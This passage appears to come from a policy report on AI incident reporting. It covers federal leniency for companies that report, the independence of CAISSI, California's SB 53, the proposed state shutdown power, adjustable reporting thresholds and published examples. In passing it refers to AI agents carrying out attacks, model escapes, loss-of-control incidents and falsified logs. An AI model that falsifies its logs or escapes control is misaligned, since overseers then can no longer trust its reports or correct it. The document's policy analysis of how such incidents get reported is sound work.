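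No published statutory definition or scale of fines backs these demands. Michael has threatened export controls on companies that do not cooperate with the government (The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*). A company that couldn't tell what cooperation required might report a great deal as a precaution.

On 12 November the task force changed its approach and asked federal agencies to be more lenient with companies that report. Accounts differ on which companies it meant. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites an unnamed official who said agencies should cap regulatory liability for 12 months or longer to get AI companies to report major incidents. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) instead describes at least 12 months of flexibility for companies that are affected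 by AI-driven attacks and report in good faith. Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026) also describes an effort to get reports from critical sectors.

Leniency for a hospital attacked by an AI agent would encourage the hospital to report the incident. But it would give the agent's developer no reason to report, and the developer may be the only party that knows what the agent was trying to do.

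It is also unclear whether companies would trust the federal government as pilots trust NASA. One of the guidance's three publishers, CAISSI, is a Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried in November, reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If companies believe their reports will reach officials who can restrict their exports, a promise of confidentiality will not reassure them much.

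SB 53 could link the two systems. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance with reporting standards equivalent to California's or stricter, and developers can then comply with those instead. But a developer that wanted to report as little as possible would have no reason to choose a broader federal definition.

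### California's plans and thresholds an agency can change

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hacks (Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, the state released recommendations that include expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (Governor of California (2026), in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The announcement does not give a new definition.

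The shutdown power would make early reports more valuable, since officials can't stop a dangerous model they don't know about. It would also make reporting riskier, because a candid report might lead the state to shut down a developer's most valuable product, in addition to causing bad publicity. California could reduce this problem by guaranteeing that a report alone would never justify a shutdown, and by relying on independent testers to find incidents that companies don't report.

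Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have narrow authority to adjust what companies must report. Some events matter mainly because they are new, and once officials understand them, further reports add little. An adjustable threshold can correct too much or too little reporting if the agency receives enough reports to see what to change, as NHTSA did with minor crashes.

An agency left to write the definition may never settle it, or may settle it on the companies' terms. Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, objects that the framework depends on definitions that do not exist and leaves a federal centre to develop them with the companies it would measure. The institute compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with CIRCIA's unsettled definition. A legislature could limit the harm from a delay by listing stolen model weights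 and break-ins in the statute itself, so that companies must report them from the first day while the agency defines less obvious categories.

Choosing which reports deserve attention is a separate task. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues identifies how to sort incident information as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Its general approach is to trust companies to design their own safety practices while giving officials the means to verify the companies' claims. This makes sense for practices that are still developing, but an office can sort only the reports it receives. If companies also interpret the incident definition for themselves, officials will need access to some of the events they chose not to report.

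### Published examples and feedback

An agency can clarify a vague definition without amending it by publishing examples of events that do and do not count. If California announced that falsified logs in routine use normally show a "materially increased" risk, a company that found such logs would find it much harder to argue that it need not report them. If the state also announced that minor errors in logs do not count, the office would receive fewer defensive reports.

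People who apply these definitions have few shared examples so far. The federal guidance tells each company to write its own criteria and severity scores for control incidents, and leaves common scores to future work. Two companies could therefore follow the guidance and rate the same escape differently. Matias and Zhang argue that transparency will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting incidents and analysing them afterwards. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 400 people, whose findings will feed into revised guidance.

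Companies may treat the examples in a definition as a complete list and ignore anything that does not resemble one. Examples also do not remove a company's other reasons for reporting or staying silent. Fear of lawsuits, for instance, leads to some needless drug reports.

Feedback on individual reports may work better when there are so few developers. An official could tell a company that its last three filings weren't useful, or that a brief mention in a quarterly table should have been a separate report. GovAI would go further and require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, with follow-up checks and a way to share the lessons across the industry. Arnold and Llerena warn that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' internal-use assessments, so a warning could stay within one agency while another company makes the same mistake.

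Real examples would often identify the company involved, so an agency could use invented ones, like the six in the table. It could publish its decision on whether each is a reportable incident before any developer had to make a similar decision within 72 hours.
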